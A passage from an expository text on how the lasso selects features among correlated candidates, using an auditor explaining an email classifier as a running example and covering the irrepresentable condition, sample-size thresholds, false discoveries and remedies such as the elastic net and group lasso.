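The lasso keeps only one of the two features more often when the list is shorter. At λ = 0.6, the lead one feature needs to exclude the other falls to about 0.009, and about two samples in three give a single feature. If an auditor has room for only one of the two, the choice between them is always effectively random.

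More data helps, but the amount needed depends on how similar the candidates are. The chance of selecting just one feature depends on n and ρ mainly through the product n(1 − ρ). With 5,000 emails and a correlation of 0.95, the lasso would almost always select both. If the correlation were 0.999, the odds would be about the same as with 100 emails and 0.95. If the true correlations with the target differ by more than the lead needed, the lasso will select only the stronger candidate once there is enough data.

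*Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (2026) gives an example from NKI70, a breast cancer data set. The lasso selected four genes as predictors of survival time. When the researchers repeated the selection on resampled data, other genes entered. One was IGFBP5, which has a correlation of 0.978 in absolute value with IGFBP5.1, one of the original four. PRC1, also on the original list, has correlations of 0.830 and 0.818 with two of the others, NUSAP1 and CENPA. The researchers considered substitution between correlated genes a plausible explanation for some of the changes. In their main analyses, the interval for PRC1's coefficient still excluded zero after they allowed for reselection, but the intervals for the other three original genes did not.

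### Why accuracy gives no warning

If each feature's true correlation with the target is 0.775, either feature alone explains 0.775², or 60.1 per cent, of the variance in the target, and the two together explain 2 × 0.775²/1.95, or 61.6 per cent. An auditor who lists only x₁ and another who lists only x₂, each with a coefficient of 0.5, have the same expected error on new emails, so neither can tell from the error that an equally accurate list exists.

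The original sample can make the choice look well founded. In the first row of the table, x₁ explains 64 per cent of the variance and x₂ only 56 per cent. Cross-validation offers little protection, because its ten parts come from the same 100 emails and so tend to reproduce the same accidental lead.

The two lists predict equally well only while x₁ and x₂ stay correlated. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) uses duplicated features to show how large the error can be when they don't. It starts with a data set in which every feature appears twice, and adds one observation in which the first copies are all zero, the second copies are not, and the target is zero. One lasso solution puts all the weight on the first copies and predicts the added observation perfectly. If the analyst removes that observation, a solution with all the weight on the second copies becomes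 just as good on the remaining data. Its error on the removed observation can be as large as the lasso's worst possible error on the original, unduplicated features. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this worst case, whereas the corresponding bound for ridge regression shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

This result concerns predictions rather than the stability of the list, and it assumes an unlucky choice between tied solutions and an observation designed to separate the copies. Similar observations can occur in practice, though. Word count and character count are closely correlated in ordinary emails, but an email containing a 2,000-character web link has many characters and few words. The auditors' two lists would give very different predictions for that email.

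### Two proxies for a hidden variable

Statisticians had long observed that the lasso tends to select one feature from a highly correlated group. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, gave what they believe is the first precise statement of this with a proof. In their setting, the target depends on a variable Z that the analyst can't observe and a feature x₃ that the analyst can:

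y = β_Z Z + x₃ + ε

In place of Z, the analyst has two equally good proxies, x₁ = Z + ζ₁ and x₂ = Z + ζ₂. The theorem assumes that:

- Z, x₃, ε, ζ₁ and ζ₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and Z and x₃ have variance 1.
- ζ₁ and ζ₂ both have variance 10/√(n log n), so the proxies become more alike as the sample grows.
- β_Z lies in a range slightly above 1, which narrows towards 1 as n grows. Z therefore matters a little more than x₃. If it mattered much more, a second proxy could be worth more than x₃.
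- n is above a minimum that depends on the variance of ε.

By the theorem, x₁ then enters the lasso path first and x₃ second with probability at least ½ minus an error term that shrinks in proportion to (log n)^(3/2)/n^(1/4). By symmetry, the same bound holds for x₂ followed by x₃. With a large enough sample, the first two features on the path are therefore almost certain to be one of the proxies and then x₃, with each proxy about equally likely.

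As in the two-feature calculation, when the coefficient of x₁ grows, x₁ explains the part of the target that x₂ would have explained, so the residual correlation of x₂ falls almost as fast as that of x₁. The residual correlation of x₃ hardly changes, so x₃ ties with x₁ before x₂ does.

The theorem's conditions require more than 44,000 observations even with almost no noise in the target, and at that size the two proxies have a correlation of about 0.986. The error term also shrinks slowly. The theorem proves that the lasso's choice between the proxies is a coin toss in one idealised case, and the evidence for ordinary sample sizes comes from simulation.

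In one simulation, Faletto and Bien used 200 observations and 100 candidates: ten proxies, each with a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden variable, ten weaker features that also affected the target, and 80 useless ones. They ran the lasso on many random halves of the data. Any one proxy would have predicted the target better than any candidate that wasn't a proxy, yet the lasso selected each proxy less often than many of the weaker features, because its selections were divided among the proxies. Judging a feature's importance by how often it is selected therefore underrates features that have close substitutes, so Faletto and Bien propose counting selections by cluster.

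### The Rashomon effect

Near-duplicates are the simplest source of the Rashomon effect, which Breiman (2001) named in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* after a Japanese film in which four witnesses tell very different stories about the same incident. His main example was choosing the best five of 30 variables by ordinary regression. Of the about 140,000 possible sets, many usually have a squared error within 1 per cent of the lowest. He illustrated this with three equations. The first and third shared only x₈, with coefficients of −0.6 and −13.2, and the second shared no variables with either.

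Breiman connected this to instability. When many models have about the same error, a slight change in the data can change which one the analyst chooses. In his experiments with decision trees, removing a random 2 to 3 per cent of the data could produce quite a different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only its random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

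Checking for highly correlated pairs of features will not catch every case, because several features together can stand in for one or more others even if no two are close substitutes. For example, the number of sentences and the average sentence length might each correlate modestly with word count but together predict it well.

Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that noise in the outcome is an important reason many models perform about equally well. Noise makes complex models do worse on new data, so analysts turn to simpler ones, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. She also argues that when there are many good models, some are likely to be simple. If so, the conditions that let the auditor find an accurate list of five features also make several such lists likely.

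Rudin adds that the effect may be weaker when the outcome isn't noisy, and the two-feature example is consistent with this. If both true correlations were 0.98 instead of 0.775, the standard error of the difference between the sample correlations at n = 100 would be only about 0.004. At λ = 0.3, the lasso would exclude one feature only if its sample correlation were at least about 0.035 below the other's, so it would almost always select both. This is encouraging for explaining a model's output, where the only noise is the part that a weighted sum of the candidates can't express. But with a poor set of candidates, that part could be most of the output.

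One response is to study many good models instead of one. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) points out that a linear model's coefficients measure importance only for that model. It describes methods that estimate the set of all near-optimal models and report how much each feature's importance varies across it. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) does this for simulated data with 1,000 observations and 1,000 correlated candidates, using a pool of 1,000 near-optimal classifiers with ten features each. Feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600 and had a similar importance score, so the researchers suggested that the two were nearly interchangeable, which a single best model would not have revealed.

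### Harmless and misleading swaps

Replacing word count with character count usually does no harm. Both measure the length of an email, and the manager learns from either list that long emails get higher scores. The swap between IGFBP5.1 and IGFBP5 is probably harmless too, since the names suggest two measurements of the same gene. Swapping PRC1 and NUSAP1 could do harm because they are different genes, and a biologist who studied the wrong one could waste years.

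A swap is misleading when it replaces a feature that affects the target with one that is only a proxy for that feature. Suppose the classifier's score depends on "refund" but not on "money back". A list with "money back" in place of "refund" may still predict the scores well, but adding that phrase to an email will not change its score. Whether a swap is harmless also depends on how the reader will use the list. If the classifier cuts off every email after a fixed number of characters, an engineer looking for that fault needs the list to include character count rather than word count.

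*Accept-Reject Lasso* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) draws a related distinction between truly redundant features, which can substitute for each other, and falsely redundant ones, which are correlated only because of how the data were collected. In its example, a drug has no effect on survival, but a hospital that treats severe cases uses it more than one that treats mild cases, so the drug is correlated with death in the pooled data. If severity is missing from the candidates, or poorly measured, a lasso could select the drug in its place.

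One proposal is to divide the data into clusters and run the lasso on each, on the theory that a true correlation will hold in every cluster while a spurious one may disappear. If a drug predicts death only because the data combine two hospitals, it will no longer predict death within either one. Clustering can expose such accidents of data collection, but a correlation can hold in every cluster and still mislead. For example, people who write "refund" may also write "money back" in every department and every month, even though the classifier responds to only one of the phrases.

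With just two candidates, the lasso is fairly good at distinguishing a cause from its proxy, provided the cause is among the candidates and accurately measured. If x₂ is related to the target only through x₁, then c₂ = ρc₁. The lead of x₁ is therefore (1 − ρ)c₁, which is always more than the (1 − ρ)(c₁ − λ) needed to keep x₂ out of the model. Sampling noise can occasionally give the proxy the higher correlation. With c₁ = 0.775, ρ = 0.95 and 100 normally distributed observations, this happens in about one sample in thirty.

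Poor measurement can undo this advantage. Suppose the classifier responds to anger, and the auditor's anger labels have a correlation of 0.8 with the anger it detects. If the share of capital letters has a correlation of 0.85 with that anger, and neither measure is otherwise related to the score, capital letters will predict the score better than the labels do. Capital letters will tend to enter the path first in most samples, so resampling would not reveal the problem. Selecting them is the right choice for prediction. Faletto and Bien show that a proxy for a hidden variable with coefficient β_Z predicts better than a directly observed feature with coefficient β whenever β_Z²/β² is greater than 1 plus the variance of the proxy's noise. If that variance is 0.25, the hidden variable's coefficient needs to be only about 12 per cent larger than the observed feature's.

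The lasso can also select a proxy for several causes ahead of the causes themselves, even when all of them are perfectly measured. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, note that when an irrelevant feature is highly correlated with relevant ones, the lasso may be unable to distinguish them, whatever the amount of data or the penalty strength. In the earlier example with deadlines and refunds, word count has no effect of its own on the score but stays in the selected set until λ reaches zero. That example uses the true correlations, without sampling noise, so collecting more emails would not remove word count.

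## When does the lasso find the right set?

To judge whether a selection is right, one needs a correct answer to compare it with. Statisticians usually get one by assuming that the target really is a weighted sum of a few candidates plus noise:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ + ε

Most of the βs are exactly zero. The s features with non-zero true coefficients are the relevant ones, and they form the right set.

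Explanations of neural networks seldom satisfy this assumption. For the auditor's classifier, the weighted sum of all 300 measurements that best approximates the scores would almost certainly have 300 non-zero coefficients, many of them tiny, so no list of five is right in this sense. The theory is still useful because it covers a favourable case. If the lasso picks the wrong features when the true model is linear, sparse and built from the candidate features, there is little reason to expect it to do better on a network.

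In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, Zhao and Yu (2006) asked when the chance of finding exactly the right set, with the right signs, approaches 1 as the sample grows. They considered two cases, one where λ must be fixed in advance for each sample size and one where a suitable λ only has to exist somewhere on each sample's path. Apart from a technicality, the same condition determines the answer in both cases. Meinshausen and Bühlmann independently found a similar condition in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, where they used the lasso to map which variables in a large collection depend on each other.

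### The irrepresentable condition

Take an irrelevant feature and use ordinary least squares to predict it from the relevant ones. Flip the sign of each weight whose relevant feature has a negative coefficient in the true model, then add up the weights. Call the total the feature's signed overlap. Zhao and Yu's irrepresentable condition is that every irrelevant feature has a signed overlap strictly between −1 and 1. In matrix form,

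|C_NS C_SS⁻¹ sign(β_S)| < 1

for every irrelevant feature. C_SS holds the correlations among the relevant features, C_NS holds those between the irrelevant and relevant features, and sign(β_S) is a column of +1s and −1s.

The condition follows from the lasso's optimality conditions. Suppose there is no noise and the lasso has selected exactly the right features with the right signs. Each selected feature then has a correlation of λ or −λ with the residual, depending on the sign of its coefficient. The residual is the part of these features' effects that the penalty removed, so it is a linear combination of them. An irrelevant feature therefore correlates with the residual only through its overlap with the relevant features, and this correlation equals λ times its signed overlap. The lasso can leave the feature out only if the correlation is at most λ in absolute value. The λ cancels, so the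 signed overlap must be at most 1 in absolute value, whatever the choice of λ.

Zhao and Yu illustrate this with three features. x₁ and x₂ are independent and both affect the target. The third has no effect of its own:

x₃ = (2/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂ + (1/3)e

where e is independent noise and every variable has variance 1. If the true coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 3, the signed overlap of x₃ is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, and the condition fails. In their simulation with 1,000 observations, x₃ entered the path first and never left. Using the true correlations instead of a sample, the lasso's coefficients for any λ below 2/3 are

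- x₁: 2 − 3λ
- x₂: 3 − 3λ
- x₃: 3λ

The coefficient of x₃ reaches zero only when the penalty does.

The lasso includes x₃ because this reduces the penalty. Adding a small amount δ to the coefficient of x₃ lets the lasso subtract 2δ/3 from each of the other two coefficients, so the sum of absolute values falls by δ/3. The predictions get slightly worse because x₃ also contains e, but the increase in squared error is proportional to δ², so it is smaller than the reduction in the penalty when δ is small enough.

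If the true coefficients are instead −2 and 3, the signed overlap is −2/3 + 2/3 = 0, and the lasso can leave x₃ out. Adding x₃ would shrink one coefficient only by enlarging the other, so it would not reduce the total penalty. Whether the lasso can exclude an irrelevant feature therefore depends on the signs of the relevant features' coefficients as well as on the correlations.

If the condition fails, more data does not fix the problem. Wainwright (2009), in *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery*, proved that with symmetric noise the chance of recovering the right features and signs is then at most one half, whatever the sample size and λ. In the example with coefficients of 2 and 3, with normal noise and a large sample, an analyst who fixes λ in advance can succeed at most about 36 per cent of the time, and one who knew the best λ for each sample would succeed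 50 per cent of the time. Those successes require λ to be about as small as the noise, and in a table with hundreds of other candidates, the lasso would select many of them at such a small λ.

With only one relevant feature, the signed overlap is a correlation, which is below 1 unless the features are duplicates. This is why the lasso could distinguish "refund" from "money back", which had a correlation of 0.75. In the earlier example with deadlines and refunds, word count had a correlation of 0.6 with each of two uncorrelated causes. The signed overlap for word count is therefore 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is above 1, so word count stays on the list.

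When there are more relevant features, much smaller individual correlations can make the lasso select an irrelevant one. *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2013) considers s independent relevant features, all with positive effects, and one irrelevant feature whose correlation with each of them is a. Once a exceeds 1/s, the lasso includes the irrelevant feature with high probability. With ten relevant features, a correlation just above 0.1 with each is enough, even though all ten together explain only about a tenth of the irrelevant feature's variance. An analyst looking through a table of correlations would probably not notice values this small.

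Javanmard and Montanari argue that this is a limit of the lasso rather than of the problem. Refitting the lasso's selected features by ordinary least squares and keeping the s with the largest coefficients recovers the right set for most values of a up to nearly 1/√s, provided the sample and the effects are large enough. In the three-feature example, refitting gives coefficients close to 2, 3 and 0, so keeping the two largest selects the right features. But the analyst has to know s. Some other methods also work without the irrepresentable condition in some settings, including the adaptive lasso, which penalises features unequally.

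### How often the condition holds

Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices and counted how many satisfied the condition when all relevant features had positive coefficients. The correlations were like those that arise by chance in a sample of p observations of p independent features.

| Share of features that are relevant | 8 features | 32 features | 128 features | 256 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
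| 1/8 | 100% | 83.1% | 43.0% | 19.5% |
| 1/4 | 72.7% | 22.3% | under 1% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 33.8% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages show how quickly the condition becomes harder to meet as the number of relevant features grows. They don't measure how often it holds in practice, because real candidates are not random in this way.

The condition holds if every pair of features has the same positive correlation, though only narrowly when that correlation is high. With five relevant features, all with positive effects, and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, each irrelevant feature has a signed overlap of about 0.98. The condition also holds, for any number of relevant features, if the features are in a sequence and their correlation shrinks by a constant factor with each step of distance. Zhao and Yu note that this pattern is typical of lasso simulations. Good results in such simulations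 therefore come from a setting where the condition is guaranteed to hold, and it may not hold for an auditor's table.

In another experiment, Zhao and Yu checked how well the condition predicts success in samples of ordinary size. They generated 100 data sets, each with 100 observations and 32 features, of which five were relevant, and ran the lasso on each with 1,000 fresh draws of noise. The condition failed in 67 of the 100 data sets. They counted a run as a success if the right set and signs appeared anywhere on the path. Nearly every run succeeded when the largest signed overlap was below about 0.8, and almost none did when it was above about 1.3. The success rate changed fastest around 1.

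### Minimum signal and sample size

Even when the irrepresentable condition holds, the lasso can miss relevant features whose effects are too small. If the relevant features are uncorrelated with each other, soft thresholding removes any whose true coefficient is smaller than λ in magnitude. Correlation can raise this threshold. In the earlier example of two features with opposite signs, each coefficient shrank by 4λ, so both true coefficients would need magnitudes above 4λ. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) proves that, in noise-free data, the irrepresentable condition prevents false selections, and adding a minimum signal size ensures that the lasso finds the whole right set.

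Noise prevents the analyst from making λ tiny. Every irrelevant feature has some chance correlation with the noise, and λ has to be larger than the largest of these correlations to keep all the irrelevant features out. For p standardised features and normal noise with standard deviation σ, the largest is roughly σ√(2 log p / n), using natural logarithms. If σ is 0.6 and there are 300 candidate features, this is about 0.2 with 100 emails and 0.03 with 5,000. With 100 emails, an auditor who sets λ this high would therefore miss a relevant feature with a true coefficient of 0.1. Javanmard and Montanari point out that no method can reliably detect coefficients much smaller than σ/√n, even when the features are uncorrelated.

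Wainwright also worked out how many observations the lasso needs. For independent, normally distributed features, the threshold is

n > 2s log(p − s) + s + 1

In large problems, the lasso almost always succeeds with clearly more observations than this threshold, given a suitable λ and strong enough signals, and almost always fails with clearly fewer, whatever λ is. The threshold depends much more on the number of relevant features than on the number of candidates. For five relevant features among 300 candidates, it is about 63 observations. Increasing the candidates to 100,000 raises it only to about 121, while having 50 relevant features among the original 300 raises it to about 603.

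The formula comes from applying the irrepresentable condition to the sample. Independent features have signed overlaps of zero in the population, but chance correlations in the sample make the overlaps vary around zero with a standard deviation of about √(s/(n − s)). The largest of the p − s signed overlaps is about √(2 log(p − s)) standard deviations from zero. Requiring the size of that overlap to be less than 1 gives Wainwright's formula, apart from the final 1.

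Chance correlations can be large when features greatly outnumber observations. With 50 observations of 1,000 independent features, a given feature's strongest sample correlation with any other is typically around 0.45. Fan and Lv (2009), in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, warn that a few such features can together replace a relevant one, even if they are unrelated to the target.

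*Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* (Wainwright, 2006) reports simulations with 128, 256 and 512 candidate features. The success rate rose steeply near the predicted threshold, and more steeply with more candidates. In one set of simulations, 40 per cent of the candidates were relevant, which puts the threshold for 512 candidates at about 2,550 observations, or five per candidate.

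The lasso can need far more data when features are correlated. The 2006 version gives a sample size that guarantees success for correlated normal features. Its condition is stricter because it adds the absolute values of the overlap weights, so opposite signs cannot cancel. If the largest such total is 1 − η, the guarantee multiplies the first term of the formula by at least 1/η². With five relevant features among 300 and a largest total of 0.9, the guarantee requires at least 5,700 observations instead of 63, though fewer may be enough. *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (2016) notes that when η is close to zero, it is hard to both select the correct model and estimate its coefficients accurately. This is one reason to remove shared correlation from the candidates before running the lasso.

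### Good predictions from the wrong features

The lasso can predict well under much weaker conditions. In the three-feature example with coefficients of 2 and 3, its expected squared error on new data exceeds the noise variance by 3λ². At λ = 0.1 the excess is 0.03, against a noise variance of 1. As the sample grows, the analyst can use a smaller λ, and the predictions become as good as if the true formula were known. But x₃ still has a coefficient of 3λ, so the selected set of features is still wrong.

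According to Hesterberg and colleagues, Greenshtein and Ritov showed that, with a suitable λ, the lasso's prediction error approaches the noise variance even if the number of candidate features grows as a power of the sample size. The result places no strict conditions on how the features correlate. A prediction depends only on the weighted sum of the features, and many different sets of coefficients can give almost the same sum.

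Estimating coefficients accurately is harder than predicting but easier than selecting the exact set. Meinshausen and Yu (2009), in *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data*, showed that the estimated coefficients can approach the true ones even when the irrepresentable condition fails. The lasso then keeps all the important features with high probability and adds a limited number of irrelevant ones with small coefficients. Their result requires that small groups of candidates not be too close to linearly dependent, which rules out exact duplicates. No method can determine which of two equally short lists is right if both reproduce the target exactly.

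For this reason, Hesterberg and colleagues suggest using the lasso to cut a very large number of candidates to a manageable set, then using a second method for the final selection. An auditor could reasonably use the lasso to reduce 300 measurements to 40, but presenting those 40 as the measurements that matter is riskier.

Even when the irrepresentable condition holds, the lasso selects irrelevant features if λ is tuned for prediction, as it did under cross-validation. Suppose the auditor's 300 candidates are uncorrelated and five of them have strong effects. An irrelevant feature's average product with the target is then noise with a standard deviation of σ/√n. If λ is 3.4 of these standard deviations, the lasso selects exactly the five relevant features in about four samples out of five, but it also shrinks each of their coefficients by 3.4 standard deviations. The expected prediction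 error is lowest when λ is about 1.8 standard deviations, and the lasso then selects all five relevant features and about 22 irrelevant ones. Those 22 have small coefficients and do little harm to the predictions. The larger λ gives a much more accurate list of features, but the prediction error in excess of the noise variance is more than twice as large.

Collecting more emails doesn't reduce the 22, because the best λ for prediction falls at the same rate as the noise. This helps explain why large samples did not eliminate the false discoveries from cross-validation in the simulations by Xu, Ferreira and Tegge. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* proves more generally that the ideal penalty for prediction fails to recover the true model consistently.

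### False discoveries with independent features

The lasso can select many wrong features even when the candidates are uncorrelated and the true effects are strong. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) showed this in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* by simulating 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent features. Two hundred features had a true coefficient of 4, the other 800 had no effect, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1.

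In all 100 runs, an irrelevant feature entered the path before the lasso had found 44 per cent of the 200 relevant ones. On average, the lasso had found only about 32 relevant features when the first irrelevant one entered. By the time the last relevant feature entered, between 22 and 54 irrelevant ones had entered, making up 15 per cent of the list on average. By contrast, when the researchers ranked the features by the size of their ordinary least-squares coefficients, the top 200 were almost certain to be the right ones.

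This is consistent with Wainwright's result. For 200 relevant features among 1,000, the threshold is about 2,875 observations, far more than 1,010. Su and colleagues studied the case where the relevant features are a fixed share of the candidates and the number of observations grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

They proved that, in this setting, finding any given share of the relevant features means that at least a certain share of the list will be false. This minimum applies for any choice of λ and any strength of effect, even if there is no noise. For a problem with the proportions of their simulation, their formula gives a minimum of about 15 per cent when the lasso has found every relevant feature, which matches the simulated average. An analyst can lower the false share by stopping earlier on the path, but will then miss more of the relevant features.

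Su and colleagues attribute the false selections to shrinkage, which leaves a large part of the selected features' effects in the residual. They call this leftover part "shrinkage noise". Each irrelevant feature has small chance correlations with the 200 relevant ones, and these add up. With 1,010 observations, the chance signed overlaps of the 800 irrelevant features have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so about 35 of them should fall outside the range from −1 to 1. In a list of 235 features, 35 false ones is again 15 per cent.

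Least squares doesn't shrink its coefficients, so it adds no shrinkage noise. In this simulation, its coefficients have an error of about 0.33, small compared with a true coefficient of 4. Su and colleagues also proved that penalizing the number of features, as best subset selection does, can separate relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly when the effects are strong enough.

Zhao and Yu had explained the case of correlated features in much the same way, saying that the lasso brings in irrelevant features to compensate for shrinking the relevant ones too much. But their x₃ has a real correlation with the relevant features, which, unlike a chance correlation, does not fade as the sample grows.

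Low noise made the choice between two near-duplicates more stable, but it does not remove shrinkage noise. If a classifier adds up small contributions from a large share of the candidate features, the lasso may list features that the classifier ignores, even if the auditor records every score exactly.

The lasso finds the right set more easily when fewer features are relevant, but it can still make mistakes. In a simulation with 250 observations and 1,000 independent features, 18 were relevant, each with a coefficient of about 9.3. By the time the last relevant feature entered, an average of 13.4 per cent of the selected features were irrelevant. Without noise, the average was 1.7 per cent, and the lasso recovered the set perfectly in 75 per cent of runs. Wainwright's formula puts the threshold for this problem at about 267 observations, slightly more than the simulation had. In another simulation,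 with 1,000 observations, 1,000 features and very strong effects, all the relevant features entered before any irrelevant ones when only a few features were relevant. When more than about 72 were relevant, irrelevant features began to enter much earlier.

### What a user can check

The irrepresentable condition depends on which features are relevant and on the signs of their coefficients, which the analyst is trying to find. *The sparsity and bias of the Lasso selection in high-dimensional linear regression* (2008) notes that without knowing the relevant features, it is unclear how to verify the condition except through simple bounds on the correlations. One such bound, from Zhao and Yu, guarantees the condition when at most s features are relevant and every pairwise correlation is below 1/(2s − 1) in absolute value.

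For five relevant features, this limit is about 0.11. The auditor's table fails the test because word count and character count have a correlation of 0.95. Even 300 independent features would probably fail with 1,000 emails, because the largest of their 44,850 pairwise correlations would be around 0.14 by chance. A table that fails this test may still meet the condition, which can hold with much higher correlations.

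Calculating the signed overlap of each feature the lasso left out, relative to the features it selected, is a nearly worthless check on whether it found the right set. Javanmard and Montanari's analysis shows that when there is no noise and λ is small, these overlaps are always between −1 and 1, even if the lasso selected the wrong features. In the three-feature example, the lasso selects all three features, including the one that doesn't belong, so there is no excluded feature to test.

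The calculation is more useful for a set the auditor has some other reason to suspect. If a developer says the classifier mainly responds to deadlines and refunds, the auditor can assume that both raise the score and calculate the signed overlap of word count. A result of 1.2 means that the lasso would probably add word count to the list even if the developer is right, so finding it there would be weak evidence against the developer's claim.

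The auditor can also test the lasso on an artificial score whose true coefficients are known. The auditor keeps the real table of 5,000 emails, picks five features at random, gives them random signs, and calculates the score from them with some added noise. The lasso should then return those five features. Repeating this with many sets of five shows roughly how often the lasso finds the right set given the correlations in this table, and which features it most often adds by mistake. But apart from the noise, the artificial score is always a weighted sum of columns in the table. If the classifier responds to sarcasm and no column measures it, the lasso could pass this test every time and still give a misleading list for the real scores.

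## Which changes to the method help with correlated candidates?

Statisticians have proposed many changes to the lasso for tables like the auditor's, where candidates are correlated. Some keep a whole group of correlated features on the list, some keep one representative, and some transform the data to remove the correlation before the lasso runs. The best choice depends partly on the reader. Zou and Hastie had gene studies in mind, with thousands of genes and often fewer than 100 samples. If one gene in a pathway matters, a biologist wants to see the others too. The auditor's manager asked for five measurements and would prefer that no two of them measure the length of an email.

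### Elastic net

The elastic net adds a ridge penalty to the lasso's. It minimises

(1/2n)‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁ + (λ₂/2)‖β‖²

where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients and λ₂ sets the strength of the ridge penalty. The absolute-value penalty still makes some coefficients exactly zero, while the squared penalty favours sharing a coefficient among similar features.

Take two features with a correlation of 0.95 with each other and correlations of 0.80 and 0.75 with the target. At λ = 0.3, the lasso gave them coefficients of 0.5 and 0. With λ₂ = 0.5, the optimality conditions for keeping both are

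1.5β₁ + 0.95β₂ = 0.5
0.95β₁ + 1.5β₂ = 0.45

The coefficients are about 0.24 and 0.15, so both features stay. The gap between them is (c₁ − c₂)/(1 − ρ + λ₂), or 1.8 times the lead of x₁ over x₂, compared with 20 times for the lasso when both features stayed. Excluding x₂ would now take a lead of about 0.18 instead of 0.025. The standard error of the lead is only about 0.02 with 100 emails, so sampling noise would almost never remove either feature.

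Zou and Hastie proved a bound on the gap that holds whatever other candidates are in the table. Subtracting one feature's optimality condition from the other's, when both coefficients have the same sign, gives

λ₂(β₁ − β₂) = average of (x₁ − x₂) × residual

The average of (x₁ − x₂)² is 2(1 − ρ), and the variance of the residual is at most 1 when the target is standardised. Therefore

|β₁ − β₂| ≤ √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂

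The bound is loose here (0.63, when the actual gap is 0.09), but it shrinks to zero as the correlation approaches 1. In *On grouping effect of elastic net*, Zhou (2013) showed that the bound also holds for coefficients with different signs, and tightened it for models that fit the data well.

The two penalties together shrink the coefficients twice. Zou and Hastie found that this made predictions poor unless the method was very close to either ridge regression or the lasso, so they multiply the final coefficients by 1 + λ₂. In the example, that gives 0.36 and 0.22. They also showed that the rescaled method is equivalent to a lasso with every correlation between candidates divided by 1 + λ₂. With λ₂ = 0.5, a correlation of 0.95 becomes 0.63. As λ₂ grows, these correlations shrink toward zero, and the method approaches soft-thresholding each candidate's correlation with the target.

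This makes the lasso less effective at excluding redundant features. In the earlier example with "refund", exclamation marks and "money back", the lasso at λ = 0.2 left out "money back", which predicted the score only through its overlap with "refund". With λ₂ = 0.5, the elastic net's coefficients before rescaling are 0.36 for "refund", 0.07 for exclamation marks and 0.09 for "money back". The elastic net therefore includes the redundant phrase and gives it a larger coefficient than exclamation marks, which add information of their own.

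The elastic net can also produce very long lists. It can keep more features than there are observations, so with 32 deletions it could keep all 98 sentences of the Antarctica document. In simulations by Liu and Zhang with 1,000 candidates, 300 of them relevant in most settings, the elastic net tuned by cross-validation usually kept about 960. A list that includes nearly every candidate is bound to be stable. The lasso kept between 57 and 152. In *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling*, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared methods for predicting the production rate of riboflavin (vitamin B2) on a standard data set with 71 bacterial samples and 4,088 genes. The elastic net selected 73 genes and the lasso 41.

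An auditor can still get five features by raising λ, but a single group of near-duplicates might then take most of the places.

### Group lasso

If the analyst already knows which features belong together, the group lasso can select or drop each group as a unit. It minimises

(1/2n)‖y − Xβ‖² + λ Σ √p_g ‖β_g‖

where the sum runs over the groups, p_g is the number of features in group g, and ‖β_g‖ is the square root of the sum of their squared coefficients. The square root matters because it makes the penalty rise at a constant rate as a group's coefficients grow from zero, just as the lasso's penalty does for one coefficient. A group whose members together explain too little therefore stays at exactly zero. Inside a selected group there is no such barrier, so normally every member gets a non-zero coefficient. With the same two features as one group and λ = 0.3, the coefficients are about 0.26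 and 0.22.

Some groups are obvious. If the auditor records the hour of sending as 24 yes-or-no columns, it makes little sense to select the 3 p.m. column without the others. Other groups are a matter of judgement, and a poor choice can mislead. If the auditor groups "refund" with "money back", the list can't include one without the other, even if the classifier responds to only one.

The sparse group lasso adds an ordinary lasso penalty to the group lasso, so that individual features can drop out of a selected group. In *A Stable Lasso*, Nouraie and colleagues tested it on simulated data with five groups of 200 features and gave it the true groups. It was still less stable and less accurate than their own method. But each group had only one relevant feature, so even with the groups known, most of the problem remained, which was to find that feature within its group.

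### Clustering before selection

An analyst who doesn't know the groups can estimate them from the correlations:

1. Calculate the correlation between every pair of candidates.
2. Put candidates in the same cluster if they are correlated above some threshold, such as 0.8 in absolute value.
3. Replace each cluster with the average of its standardised members, flipping the sign of any that run the opposite way. Alternatively, keep one member.
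4. Run the lasso on these representatives, and report each selected cluster with a list of its members.

Averaging the two features removes the instability from the two-feature example. Their standardised average has a correlation of 0.785 with the target in all five samples tabulated earlier, so its coefficient is always 0.485.

An average of correlated features can also be better than any one of them. Faletto and Bien's simulation had ten proxies, each with a correlation of 0.9 with a hidden variable. If the proxies' errors are independent, their average has a correlation of about 0.99 with that variable. But averaging dilutes a feature that matters on its own. "Refund" alone explains 64 per cent of the variance in the urgency scores, while its average with "money back" explains only 56 per cent.

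Keeping one member avoids the dilution, but if the auditor keeps whichever member correlates most with the score, the choice between word count and character count is again effectively random. A fixed rule, such as keeping the measurement that is easiest to explain, selects the same member every time.

The clusters can be unstable. With 100 emails, a sample correlation has a standard error of about 0.04 when the true value is 0.8, so a pair whose true correlation is at the threshold will be in the same cluster in only about half of samples. Clusters can also form chains. If A and B have a correlation of 0.81, as do B and C, the simplest rule puts all three together, although the correlation between A and C might be as low as 0.31. Requiring every pair in a cluster to exceed the threshold prevents this but makes the clusters smaller.

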